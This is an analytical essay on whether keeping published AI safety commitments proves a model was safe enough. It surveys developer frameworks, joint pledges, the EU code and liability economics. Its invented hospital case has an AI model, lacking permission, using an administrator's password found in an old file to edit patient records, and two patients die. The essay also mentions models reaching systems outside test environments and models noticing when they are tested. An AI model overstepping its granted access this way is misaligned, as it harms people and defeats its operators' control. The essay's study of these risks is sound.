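# Does Meeting Published Safety Commitments Show That an AI Model Was Safe Enough?

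## What developers promise and what "safe enough" can mean

Most of the large companies that build the most capable AI models have a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Many have also signed joint pledges, joined a European code of practice or adopted a technical standard. All of these are published commitments, meaning safety promises that outsiders can check a company against. Few laws set how safe a model has to be, so when a model does harm, the commitments are often the closest thing to a test of whether it was safe enough. A developer that met them has an obvious defence, but how strong that defence is depends on what "safe enough" means.

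In an invented case, a developer's framework contains two tests, one for whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and one for whether it could break into a well-defended network on its own. The developer runs both, finds the model far below the level at which it had promised extra precautions, and releases it. A hospital group then uses the model to remove duplicate entries from a pharmacy database. The model lacks permission to change some of the records, so it uses an administrator's password it finds in an old file and merges the records of patients who share a name. As a result, nurses give eleven patients the wrong dose over one weekend, and two die.

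The company kept its promise, as anyone with the framework and the test logs can confirm. That would still be true if nobody had been hurt. Compliance means having done what the commitment required, which is different from having produced a safe model.

"Safe enough" can mean that the company took reasonable care, which negligence law judges by the foreseeable risk and the precautions available. Suppose that two engineers had seen the model pick up stray passwords in trials a month before release, and that blocking this behavior would have taken a week's work. The company would then have been careless even though it kept its promise. If nobody had ever seen a model do this, the company may well have been careful, despite the patients' deaths.

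A design defect in a model would be a fault in how it was designed, judged mainly by the product's safety rather than its maker's conduct. A careful company can therefore still ship a defective design. In practice, safety and conduct are hard to separate because many American courts ask whether a safer alternative design was feasible, which involves much of the same evidence about the maker's precautions.

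The model can also be judged by whether it was as safe as the public may demand. The patients had probably never thought about the database software, but they could still insist that it not bypass a barrier meant to keep it out. Lawyers use the term "entitled expectation" for the safety that people may legitimately demand of a product, which can be more or less than they actually expect. Someone who believes that a chatbot never makes mistakes, for example, expects more than they are entitled to. European product liability law bases its test of defect on this idea, so a European court would decide whether the model was defective largely by considering what safety people were entitled to expect. Regulators and voters can also act on the public's demand for safety, and they are not bound by any court's definition of a defect.

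A developer can also break a safety commitment even though its model is safe enough. If it forgot to run one of the tests it promised, it has broken its word even if the model never hurts anyone.

### Why a promise about procedure does not measure behaviour

The hospital incident was a failure of alignment. A model is aligned to the extent that it acts on the legitimate intentions of its developer and users, and nobody at the hospital intended it to use that password. No current model does this perfectly, so the practical standard is adequate alignment, which means acting on those intentions reliably enough for how the model is used. A model that oversteps its instructions once in 10,000 tasks is probably fine for drafting letters that a person reads before sending. But if the same model does a million unsupervised tasks a day, it will overstep about 100 times a day. Alignment is also only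 part of safety, since a model can do harm by giving a malicious user exactly what they ask for, and much of what the frameworks cover is misuse of this kind.

A promise to test covers what the developer's staff will do, not how often the model oversteps in use. To infer from a kept promise that the model rarely oversteps, we must also assume that the tests looked for the behaviour that later mattered, that the model acts in a hospital as it did in the laboratory, that the company set its threshold for extra precautions low enough, and that the precautions work. These assumptions may often hold, but a company can fully keep its promise even when one of them is false, as the first is in the hospital case.

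A developer could instead promise a result, such as that its model will overstep no more than once in a million tasks of a given kind, and publish its method of counting. Evidence that it had kept this promise would come close to a measurement of the model's behaviour. Developers seldom make such promises, partly because nobody yet knows how to count oversteps reliably across everything a general-purpose model does.

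### Company frameworks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on the idea. The first version set out the precautions Anthropic would need at each level of model capability. Each level is a threshold, the point of capability or risk at which a framework requires further safeguards or a halt. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capable model from doing harm, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents or security that stops thieves from copying the model.

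Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, took effect on July 8, 2026, and most of its headings concern reporting. Developers report mainly through system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and describes the developer's tests and their results. A risk report covers a company's models as of a given date and presents an argument about how much danger they pose with the safeguards in place.

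Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes such an argument through a chain of claims, held with different degrees of confidence. Anthropic judges it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely that they have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. If they do have such a misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes. This argument is much more directly about the model's behaviour than a log of completed tests is. But Anthropic complies with its framework by making and publishing the argument, which could still be wrong.

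The thresholds in Anthropic's framework are self-authored, meaning that the company they bind writes them, interprets them and can amend them. The August report opens with a list of changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An amendment can tighten a threshold as easily as loosen it, but "the company met its framework" always refers to a particular version on a particular date.

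There is a reasonable case for keeping the power to amend commitments. The Anthropic employee who led the drafting of version 3 defends the new version in an essay, *responsible scaling policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The essay also concedes that readers could easily take the earlier policy for a promise to pause unilaterally if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It leaves open whether the change will do good overall, which it thinks depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. GovAI's preference for honesty seems right, but it leaves outsiders unsure which of the current commitments Anthropic would keep when it next faces a hard choice.

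Companies also do most of the checking themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an in-house method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Its own report would be the test of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early, and took it off the list on October 19. The success may be genuine, but Anthropic chose the goal and the test and judged the result itself.

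Developers face some outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to request external review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Independent groups also score the published frameworks, though no company has to act on the scores.

### Joint pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with sixteen companies as the first signatories. Each company promised to publish a framework, set thresholds for risks it would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The two governments took no power to enforce these promises. No company can change the common text on its own, but each sets its own thresholds, so readers have to check a company's framework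 to see what it promised.

The American counterpart, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, came more than two years later. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed that models under test had reached computer systems outside the test environment. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI.

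Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the accord's text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls must also keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that faults are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

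Both the internal team and the outside auditor examine whether the controls are "operating as intended". The signatories then conclude that the four layers will give the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended". They do not explain why controls that work as intended would show that the models do too. The four layers also contain no threshold or acceptable level of risk. An auditor could truthfully report that every control works as the company intended even if the controls are too weak.

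The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

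As written, the agreement still goes further than the companies' Seoul commitments, in which no company promised to hire an outside auditor by a set date. But each company picks its own auditor, and the signatories will update the standards themselves at regular meetings. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

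Even the people involved disagree about how much the accord settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it "a start". If a signatory later cites the accord as proof that it did enough, it will have to explain those remarks.

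Companies do not always write the commitments they sign. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 2026) that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

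### The European code and the management standards

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more independent of the companies. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission's AI Office, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and brings a limited legal benefit under the EU's AI Act. Signatories cannot amend the code, and the AI Office, a public body that can demand documents, supervises their compliance. The safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires each signatory to write a framework and send the AI Office a report on each such model. Yet the signatory still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

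Management standards are different again, and outsiders can easily misread them. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should run its work on AI: who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and how managers review and correct. Committees of national delegates wrote the standard and revise it. A company seeking certification pays a private firm, which audits it and issues the certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. The certificate covers the management system, not the safety of any particular model, so two certified companies could release models of very different quality.

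The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, wrote the AI Risk Management Framework and can revise it. The framework covers similar topics under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. NIST issues no certificate, so a company that says it follows the framework is usually the only judge of whether it does. NIST also expressly lets each organisation decide how much risk is tolerable.

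### Three answers

People who argue over what compliance proves tend to give one of three answers. The boldest is that a developer that met a recognised commitment did enough, and no court or critic should reopen the question afterwards. This view has some merit, because a company can plan its spending around a rule announced beforehand but cannot prepare for a standard that a jury invents after an accident. Protecting companies that keep clear promises also gives them a reason to make such promises. However, it gives them a reason to make those promises easy to keep as well.

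A more modest answer is that compliance makes it more likely that the model was safe enough, or that the company was careful, but proves neither. How strong this evidence is depends on whether a developer with a dangerous model could have met the commitments just as easily, and on whether anyone independent checked.

Others hold that compliance is only a minimum, so that breaking a commitment counts against a developer but keeping every commitment does not show that it did enough. Speed limits work the same way in road law. A driver who exceeds the limit is at fault, but one who stays within it may still be at fault for driving too fast in thick fog.

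The second and third of these views are compatible, since a minimum may still be worth something as evidence. The answer can also differ from one question about the hospital to another. Compliance shows, by definition, that the company kept its word; the dispute is about whether the company took enough care, whether the model was defective and what the public may demand. The kind of commitment may matter as much as the question. A test that a regulator designed and an outsider ran could deserve more weight than a checklist that a company wrote and marked itself, even if both companies passed and both models did the same harm.

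## Theory: how much compliance can tell us

Meeting a safety commitment is evidence that a model was safe enough only if safe models meet it more often than unsafe ones do. If both meet it equally often, even a perfect record of completed tests doesn't change how likely it is that the model was safe enough.

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio, which here is the share of safe models that comply divided by the share of unsafe models that comply. We first estimate the odds that a model is safe without knowing whether its developer complied. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives the odds once we know that the developer complied, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

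### A worked example

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 models are safe enough for their use. A model picked at random then has an 80% chance of being safe, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that 95% of the safe models comply, while the other 5% miss a deadline or skip a test, and that the tests are good enough that only 20% of the unsafe models comply. Then 760 safe models and 40 unsafe ones comply, so 95% of the compliant models are safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.20, or 4.75, which raises the odds of safety from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1.

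If the commitment were easier, so that 80% of the unsafe models met it too, the compliant group would still have 760 safe models but would now have 160 unsafe ones, and compliance would raise the chance of safety only to about 83%. A developer may have behaved identically and produced the same test log in both cases, but the log is weaker evidence under the easier commitment because many more unsafe models could have produced it.

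We learn much more about a model's safety when it breaks the easy commitment than when it keeps it. Forty safe models and 40 unsafe ones break it, so a breach lowers the chance that a model is safe from 80% to 50%, whereas compliance raised it by only 3 points. The estimates, averaged across all 1,000 models, must equal the original 80%. Because 920 of those models comply, compliance cannot shift the estimate far.

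Breaking a commitment is stronger evidence than meeting it when the commitment is easy, but the reverse can be true when it is hard. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being safe, and only 30% of safe models and 2% of unsafe ones pass a test. Passing raises the chance that the model is safe to about 98%, while failing lowers it only to about 74%. Some breaches are also very weak evidence, such as filing a report two days late, which developers of safe models probably do about as often as developers of unsafe ones.

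Tests also go out of date. Suppose that half of the unsafe models in the example with good tests are unsafe in ways that appeared after the tests were written. Those models pass as often as safe ones, 95% of the time, while the other unsafe models still pass 20% of the time. Overall, 57.5% of unsafe models comply, and compliance raises the chance of safety to about 87% instead of 95%. The commitment has lost more than half its value as evidence, even though its wording is the same.

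| Unsafe models that comply | Chance of safety after compliance | Chance of safety after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 20% |
| 57.5% | about 87% | about 32% |
| 80% | about 83% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 80% |

The ratio can fall to 1 when a company writes its own threshold. If the company moves the threshold until its model passes, every model passes, safe or not, and the chance of safety stays at 80%. A company that can do this may not do it, and outsiders can sometimes check by comparing the old text with the new. But what they learn then comes from the history of amendments, and the company's statement that it met its framework adds nothing.

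People usually ask about compliance after a model has caused harm, and that harm is also evidence about whether the model was safe enough. Suppose that unsafe models cause serious accidents ten times as often as safe ones, whether or not they complied. An accident then lowers the chance that a model was safe from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to about 29% (odds of 4 to 10). Compliance with the strict commitment raises that chance to about 66%, but compliance with the easy one raises it only to 32%. A developer that could fairly put its model's chance of being safe at 95% on the day of release therefore cannot use the same figure in court after an accident.

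Nobody knows the real rates for AI models. To estimate them, we would need many models whose safety we had established some other way, and if we could do that, we would not need to rely on the commitments. Judges have a similar difficulty with ordinary products. *Evidence of Compliance* (Wittlin, 2025) finds that court opinions often fail to explain satisfactorily how, if at all, compliance bears on whether a design was defective.

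The ratio can also depend on what "safe enough" means. A company that runs its promised tests on time may well be careful in other ways, so its compliance could be decent evidence of reasonable care. This could hold even if the tests could never have detected the fault that caused the damage, and so provide almost no evidence about the design.

### One standard for firms with different risks

Even an honest, independent standard can be too low for some of the companies that meet it. Suppose ten developers are each considering a precaution that costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would do $50 million of harm at nine of them and $500 million at the tenth, whose model runs hospital systems. The precaution therefore reduces expected harm (the amount of harm multiplied by its probability) by $0.5 million at each of the nine and by $5 million at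 the tenth.

Requiring every developer to take the precaution would cost $10 million and prevent $9.5 million of harm, so a regulator that cannot tell the developers apart is right to leave it out of the standard. The tenth developer should still take the precaution, but it would have no legal reason to if complying with the standard protected it from every claim.

Liability can give the tenth developer a reason to take the precaution. Without it, the developer faces a 2% chance of a $500 million judgment, an expected cost of $10 million, so the precaution is worth its $1 million price. But if the developer has only $40 million to lose, its expected loss is $0.8 million, less than the precaution costs. Doing nothing would also be cheaper if only one accident in twenty led to a successful claim, perhaps because victims could not trace the harm to the model.

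*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983; published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 1984) presents a general model of these weaknesses. Each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how that amount varies across firms. A firm should spend on care until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm, so firms that could do more harm should spend more. A regulator that must set one level of care for all firms does best to choose the level that suits a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much and riskier firms too little. Liability makes each firm consider its own risk, but the firm discounts that risk by its chance of escaping suit and ignores any harm beyond its assets.

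Shavell proposes that firms meet the standard and also pay for harm they do. Liability leads riskier firms to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can lower it and spare the safest firms some needless expense.

In Shavell's numerical example, firms could do anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally common. Without liability, the best standard requires $86.12 of care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70, and only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm take no more care than it requires. With assets of $70,000 and suits 65% of the time, the best standard is $76. With assets of $60,000 and suits half the time, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so the best standard is again $86.12.

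These figures give an economic reason to treat breach and compliance differently. Only the very safest firms ought to spend less than $70, so a firm that breaches the $70 standard is almost certainly taking too little care. A firm that meets the standard may also be taking too little. By Shavell's formula, a firm that could do $100,000 of harm and spent only $70 on care would leave about $91 of expected harm, and spending another $22 would cut that to $10. If a court accepted $70 as enough from everyone, it would remove the threat of liability that justified so low a standard. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* recounts that American courts generally treat safety standards as minimums.

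De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2005), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, add that such a minimum does not have to be precise, because any level within a certain range works equally well. Regulators can therefore save money on research. This is sensible policy, but it means that the exact level of a standard may be weak evidence of how much care was right.

### When firms cannot predict the court

Shavell's argument depends on firms not paying for all the harm they cause. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a reason to combine standards with liability that applies even when firms can pay in full and victims always sue. In a negligence case, a court decides after the accident how much care was enough, so the firm has to guess beforehand.

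A little uncertainty about how a court will rule can make firms too cautious. Suppose that a developer already does the ideal amount of testing and expects accidents to cost $10 million. Another $0.5 million of testing would prevent only $0.2 million of harm, which would be a waste for society. But if it also lowered the chance that a court would find the developer careless from 20% to 10%, the developer would save about $1 million in expected damages, so it would pay for the testing.

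Great uncertainty has the opposite effect. A developer that faces roughly a 50% chance of liability whatever it does counts only half of the harm it prevents. It will refuse to spend $1 million to prevent $1.5 million of harm, because doing so would save it only $0.75 million. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology whose legal standard may be this hard to guess, and frontier AI is surely another.

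In one model, a mandatory safety standard raises the level of care a firm expects courts to demand, because the firm knows that no court will accept less than the standard. The firm therefore takes more care. This helps if it would otherwise have taken too little, but if uncertainty had already made it too cautious, the standard leads it to take even more unnecessary care.

Where a standard does help, Kolstad and colleagues conclude that regulators should generally set it below the ideal level of care, because fear of liability will lead firms to take the remaining care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the argument, with one mild extra assumption, in a comment of the same title. If firms face no chance of liability, however, the standard has to equal the ideal level, because nothing else will lead them to take more care. A legislature that wants compliance to end all claims should therefore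 raise the standard first. It would be a mistake to give that effect to a standard written as a minimum.

In both models, a regulator chooses the standard to keep the total cost to society as low as possible. A company that writes its own threshold probably knows more about its AI model than any regulator does, but it pays for the precautions, while strangers may bear most of the harm. Neither theoretical model gives any reason to expect such a company to choose the right threshold, even if it is honest about its choice.

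### The case for making compliance conclusive

Compliance is conclusive if a company that complied cannot be held liable, whatever else the evidence shows. A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects anyone who meets stated conditions, can work this way, and legislators have proposed several for AI. The case for such rules is serious, and it is strongest when public experts set the standards.

In *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense*, Ausness (1996) argues that federal agencies can regulate product safety more cheaply and effectively than juries can. An agency's specialist staff write specific, uniform rules in advance, which gives manufacturers fair notice before they design a product. This also addresses the waste that Kolstad and colleagues describe, since a firm that knows exactly what is enough has no reason to pay for more testing just to impress a jury. Ausness accepts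 that a strong defence might reduce safety and compensation for victims, but expects the savings in administrative costs to outweigh these losses. Under the proposed defence, victims could still challenge an obsolete or inadequate standard.

Shavell's model also gives some support for relying on experts. In an extended version, the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not, and liability cannot correct for this because firms act on their own estimates. If the true harm is $10,000 more than firms expect, the best standard in the numerical example rises from $70 to $81, and if the gap is large enough, the standard alone determines how careful firms are. If firms have overestimated the harm by $10,000, they are already too careful and the best standard is zero.

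*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) gives the most developed argument about over-deterrence. It assumes that courts make mistakes and that a firm's work benefits society more than it benefits the firm. Suppose a safe model would bring society $100 million in benefits, including $10 million for its developer. If the developer expects mistaken judgments to cost it $12 million, it will drop the project, and society will lose far more than the developer does. A regulator could save the project by examining the model beforehand and protecting the developer from lawsuits.

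Regulators make mistakes too, and how far approval should protect developers from liability depends on how much harm those mistakes would do. Suppose a regulator wrongly approves an unsafe model with $100 million of benefit, and its developer takes no further precautions. If the expected harm is $60 million, the model is still worth having, and on Schwartzstein and Shleifer's analysis approval should bar liability completely. If the expected harm is $150 million, approval should only reduce the damages, so that some developers of unsafe models stay out of the market while developers of safe ones still go ahead. Full protection is also right if the regulator never approves an unsafe design. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think full protection might suit some medicines with very high social benefits, but not cars or aeroplanes.

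Protection can also reward companies for accepting more scrutiny than the law demands. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorise and oversee several private certifiers. A developer could choose to have one of them verify that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, it would receive protection from tort liability, which covers negligence and defective products, when customers misused its models. The patients' families in the invented case could still sue, because the hospital was using its model for an ordinary purpose.

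A reward of this kind will also lead developers of unsafe models to seek certificates, since they have the most to gain from protection. A certificate is therefore good evidence only if certifiers turn most of these developers away. Ball proposes that certifiers compete, on cost among other things, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. The value of the certificates would depend heavily on how well those safeguards worked.

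Another reason to consider a reward is that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, as Ramakrishnan (2026) warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A company that finds a fault creates evidence against itself, yet society depends largely on these companies to find the faults. Protecting companies that look hard and publish what they find could help. Ramakrishnan concludes, however, that government bodies or credibly neutral experts should make sure that developers investigate properly.

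### When the case holds

Much of this case depends on rule-makers having considered and rejected the precautions they left out. Shavell (2011), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, thinks they usually did not consider them. If fire regulations do not require restaurants to remove oily rags from storage closets, it is probably because nobody at the agency thought of it.

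It costs less for courts to check precautions after an accident than for regulators to check them in advance. Suppose that checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500 and that restaurants with sprinklers have a 1% chance of a fire. Inspecting every restaurant then costs $500 per restaurant, while having a court check only after a fire costs an average of $5. In Shavell's model, random inspections narrow this gap but do not close it. Society can therefore afford to let courts consider many more precautions than regulators could inspect, and Shavell concludes that meeting the regulations should not protect a firm from a negligence claim.

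The same reasoning applies to the hospital case. The developer's framework did not mention stray passwords, but that does not show that anyone had weighed the risk and found it acceptable. The argument about fair notice is also weak if the company's own engineers had already seen the problem, because the company then had all the notice it needed.

Shavell's objection is much weaker when the rule-maker has examined the precaution in question. Suppose a public agency had studied how models handle stray passwords, compared the possible safeguards and required one of them. A jury that later demanded a different safeguard would be second-guessing people who knew more and whose judgment was not biased by an accident. It would then be reasonable to treat compliance as conclusive, provided the agency had aimed for the right level of care rather than a minimum and its findings were recent enough to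 cover the model.

It would be harder to justify for a model as a whole. Shavell's uniform standard fits badly because firms differ, and a general-purpose model raises the same problem because its uses differ. The hospital's model might draft letters for one customer and edit pharmacy records for another, with very different consequences when it oversteps. A standard that suits its average use will be too weak for editing pharmacy records.

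A less drastic option is a rebuttable presumption, under which courts infer safety from compliance until the other side disproves it. Ausness describes an earlier proposal by the legal scholar James Henderson that courts presume a product meeting federal regulations was safe unless the victim produced clear and convincing evidence that the regulation was inadequate. The worked example suggests that a presumption makes sense for strict commitments but not for easy ones. After an accident, a model that had met the strict commitment still had about a 66% chance of having been safe. For a model that had met the easy one, the chance was 32%, so a court that presumed safety would be wrong about two times in three.

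## What the commitments require and whether they were kept

Whether a developer with an unsafe model would have had trouble complying depends first on how the commitments are worded. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, studied the wording of company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The study scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria have different weights and fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). For each of the 780 scores, the study gives supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

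Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. To see what was already feasible, they calculated the total for a company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion. It was 54%, three times the median of 18%. The youth of the field may explain why no company gets near 100%, but it is a poor explanation for a score of 18% when competitors have already published better answers. It is more convincing for risk analysis, where much of the science is unsettled and matching the best companies would bring only 39%. In governance, matching them would bring 75%, against a median of 20%, and steps such as appointing a risk officer don't depend on new science.

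These percentages do not measure safety, because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did, and gave credit for having a commitment regardless of its quality. The benchmark is also partly SaferAI's own, since Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was the lead author of the paper that proposed it. A company could disagree with the benchmark and still be careful. The study is more useful as a guide to what outsiders can hold a company to.

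### What a checkable promise looks like

Under SaferAI's benchmark, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards. If a model shows that sign, the safeguards must meet the standard, and if they can't, the company pauses development or deployment. For example, a company might promise that once a model helps novices complete 20% of the steps in a mock weapons task, its filters will block 99.5% of a fixed set of requests for such help. Anyone with the test results could check whether the company had kept that promise.

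Few of the real commitments are this definite. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. For major steps such as pausing development, most wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate". A company that has promised to consider a pause can keep its promise by discussing one and deciding against it. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later, which leaves outsiders nothing to assess in advance.

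The frameworks are weak on accidents like the one at the hospital. Most companies test for listed dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, as the invented developer did, so they scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. Their measures against loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model, were mostly descriptions of open research.

Loose wording has a practical justification. Companies are writing rules for abilities that no model has yet, and a precise rule written too early can commit them to the wrong test. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may therefore be sensible, but conclude that the frameworks may work better for a company's own planning than for holding it to account. If so, compliance is a weak defence, because a planning document can be useful to the company and still be almost impossible to break. Loose wording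 is also legally safer now that California can fine a company for violating its own framework.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Many companies do not make clear who has the final say on steps such as a pause. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive with responsibility for risk, which earned it 75% on that criterion. The median score on it was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of its founders, so he is not independent of the company.

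Several companies measure the risk of their models partly against what competitors have released. This makes some sense, since holding back a model may protect nobody if an equally dangerous one is already on the market. But it can also let the accepted level of risk rise. Suppose every company promises that its next model will be no more than 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, and each uses the whole allowance. After eight releases, the risk has more than doubled, although every company has kept its promise.

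Rules about release may also fail to cover how a company uses a model before releasing it, which matters more as companies use their strongest models for their own research. Anthropic's August risk report covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before internal deployment. However, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that nothing in Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its main policy, binds the company on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Calvin's complaints and Amodei's reply.

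Calvin also objected that version 3 of Anthropic's policy had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended both the new policy and the second document as necessary for flexibility. That is a serious reason, particularly if a company that stops alone lets a less careful rival take the lead. But the change makes compliance less informative. As Calvin reads the old policy, a company that complied with it and continued development must have believed it could give that assurance. A company following the new policy might continue without that belief.

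Outsiders can judge a change like this only if they know about it. Stelling and colleagues found that several revised frameworks had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification, and that readers without a log of changes could not easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat. Anthropic's August report includes such a log. Besides the two new thresholds, it lists changes to the dates that risk reports cover, the scope of redactions, and the governance and review of the reports. Anthropic therefore revised the tests and the rules for reporting on them in the same period.

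### Filters that were off for eleven months

Even if a commitment were perfectly clear, outsiders could not tell from its wording whether the company had kept it. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from then until April 2026. This left about 400,000 conversations a day unfiltered.

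Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August, after failing to notice it for months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that the company also raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". The policy may have allowed Anthropic to exempt contractors, but the company had not knowingly done so. SaferAI gave Anthropic its top score while the filters were off, and no study of published documents could have found the problem.

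The disclosure deserves some credit. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, came away with a somewhat better opinion of the company, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. Ramakrishnan's worry about liability also applies to reputation. A company that looks for its own faults and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither, so a clean record means little if the company doesn't publish much.

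### A threshold at twice the old speed

The most closely examined commitment so far is Anthropic's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. If models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, explains that the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for meeting the threshold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that automated research explains the increase, rather than another cause, such as faster growth in computing power.

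Applying the number two takes judgment, because under the policy Anthropic chooses the earlier period and the measure of progress, and decides how firm an expectation has to be before it counts.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR had also seen non-public material, so its criticism was not only about gaps in the public version. METR (2026) later published an updated review alongside the original, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with it.

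Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less confident in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

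The public statement was consistent with the private estimate. If the estimate was more likely too high than too low, the chance that the true figure exceeded two was less than half, so "not yet" was the better guess. But a reader of the public version could not tell whether the company's estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, and that difference matters a lot for a threshold meant to give early warning.

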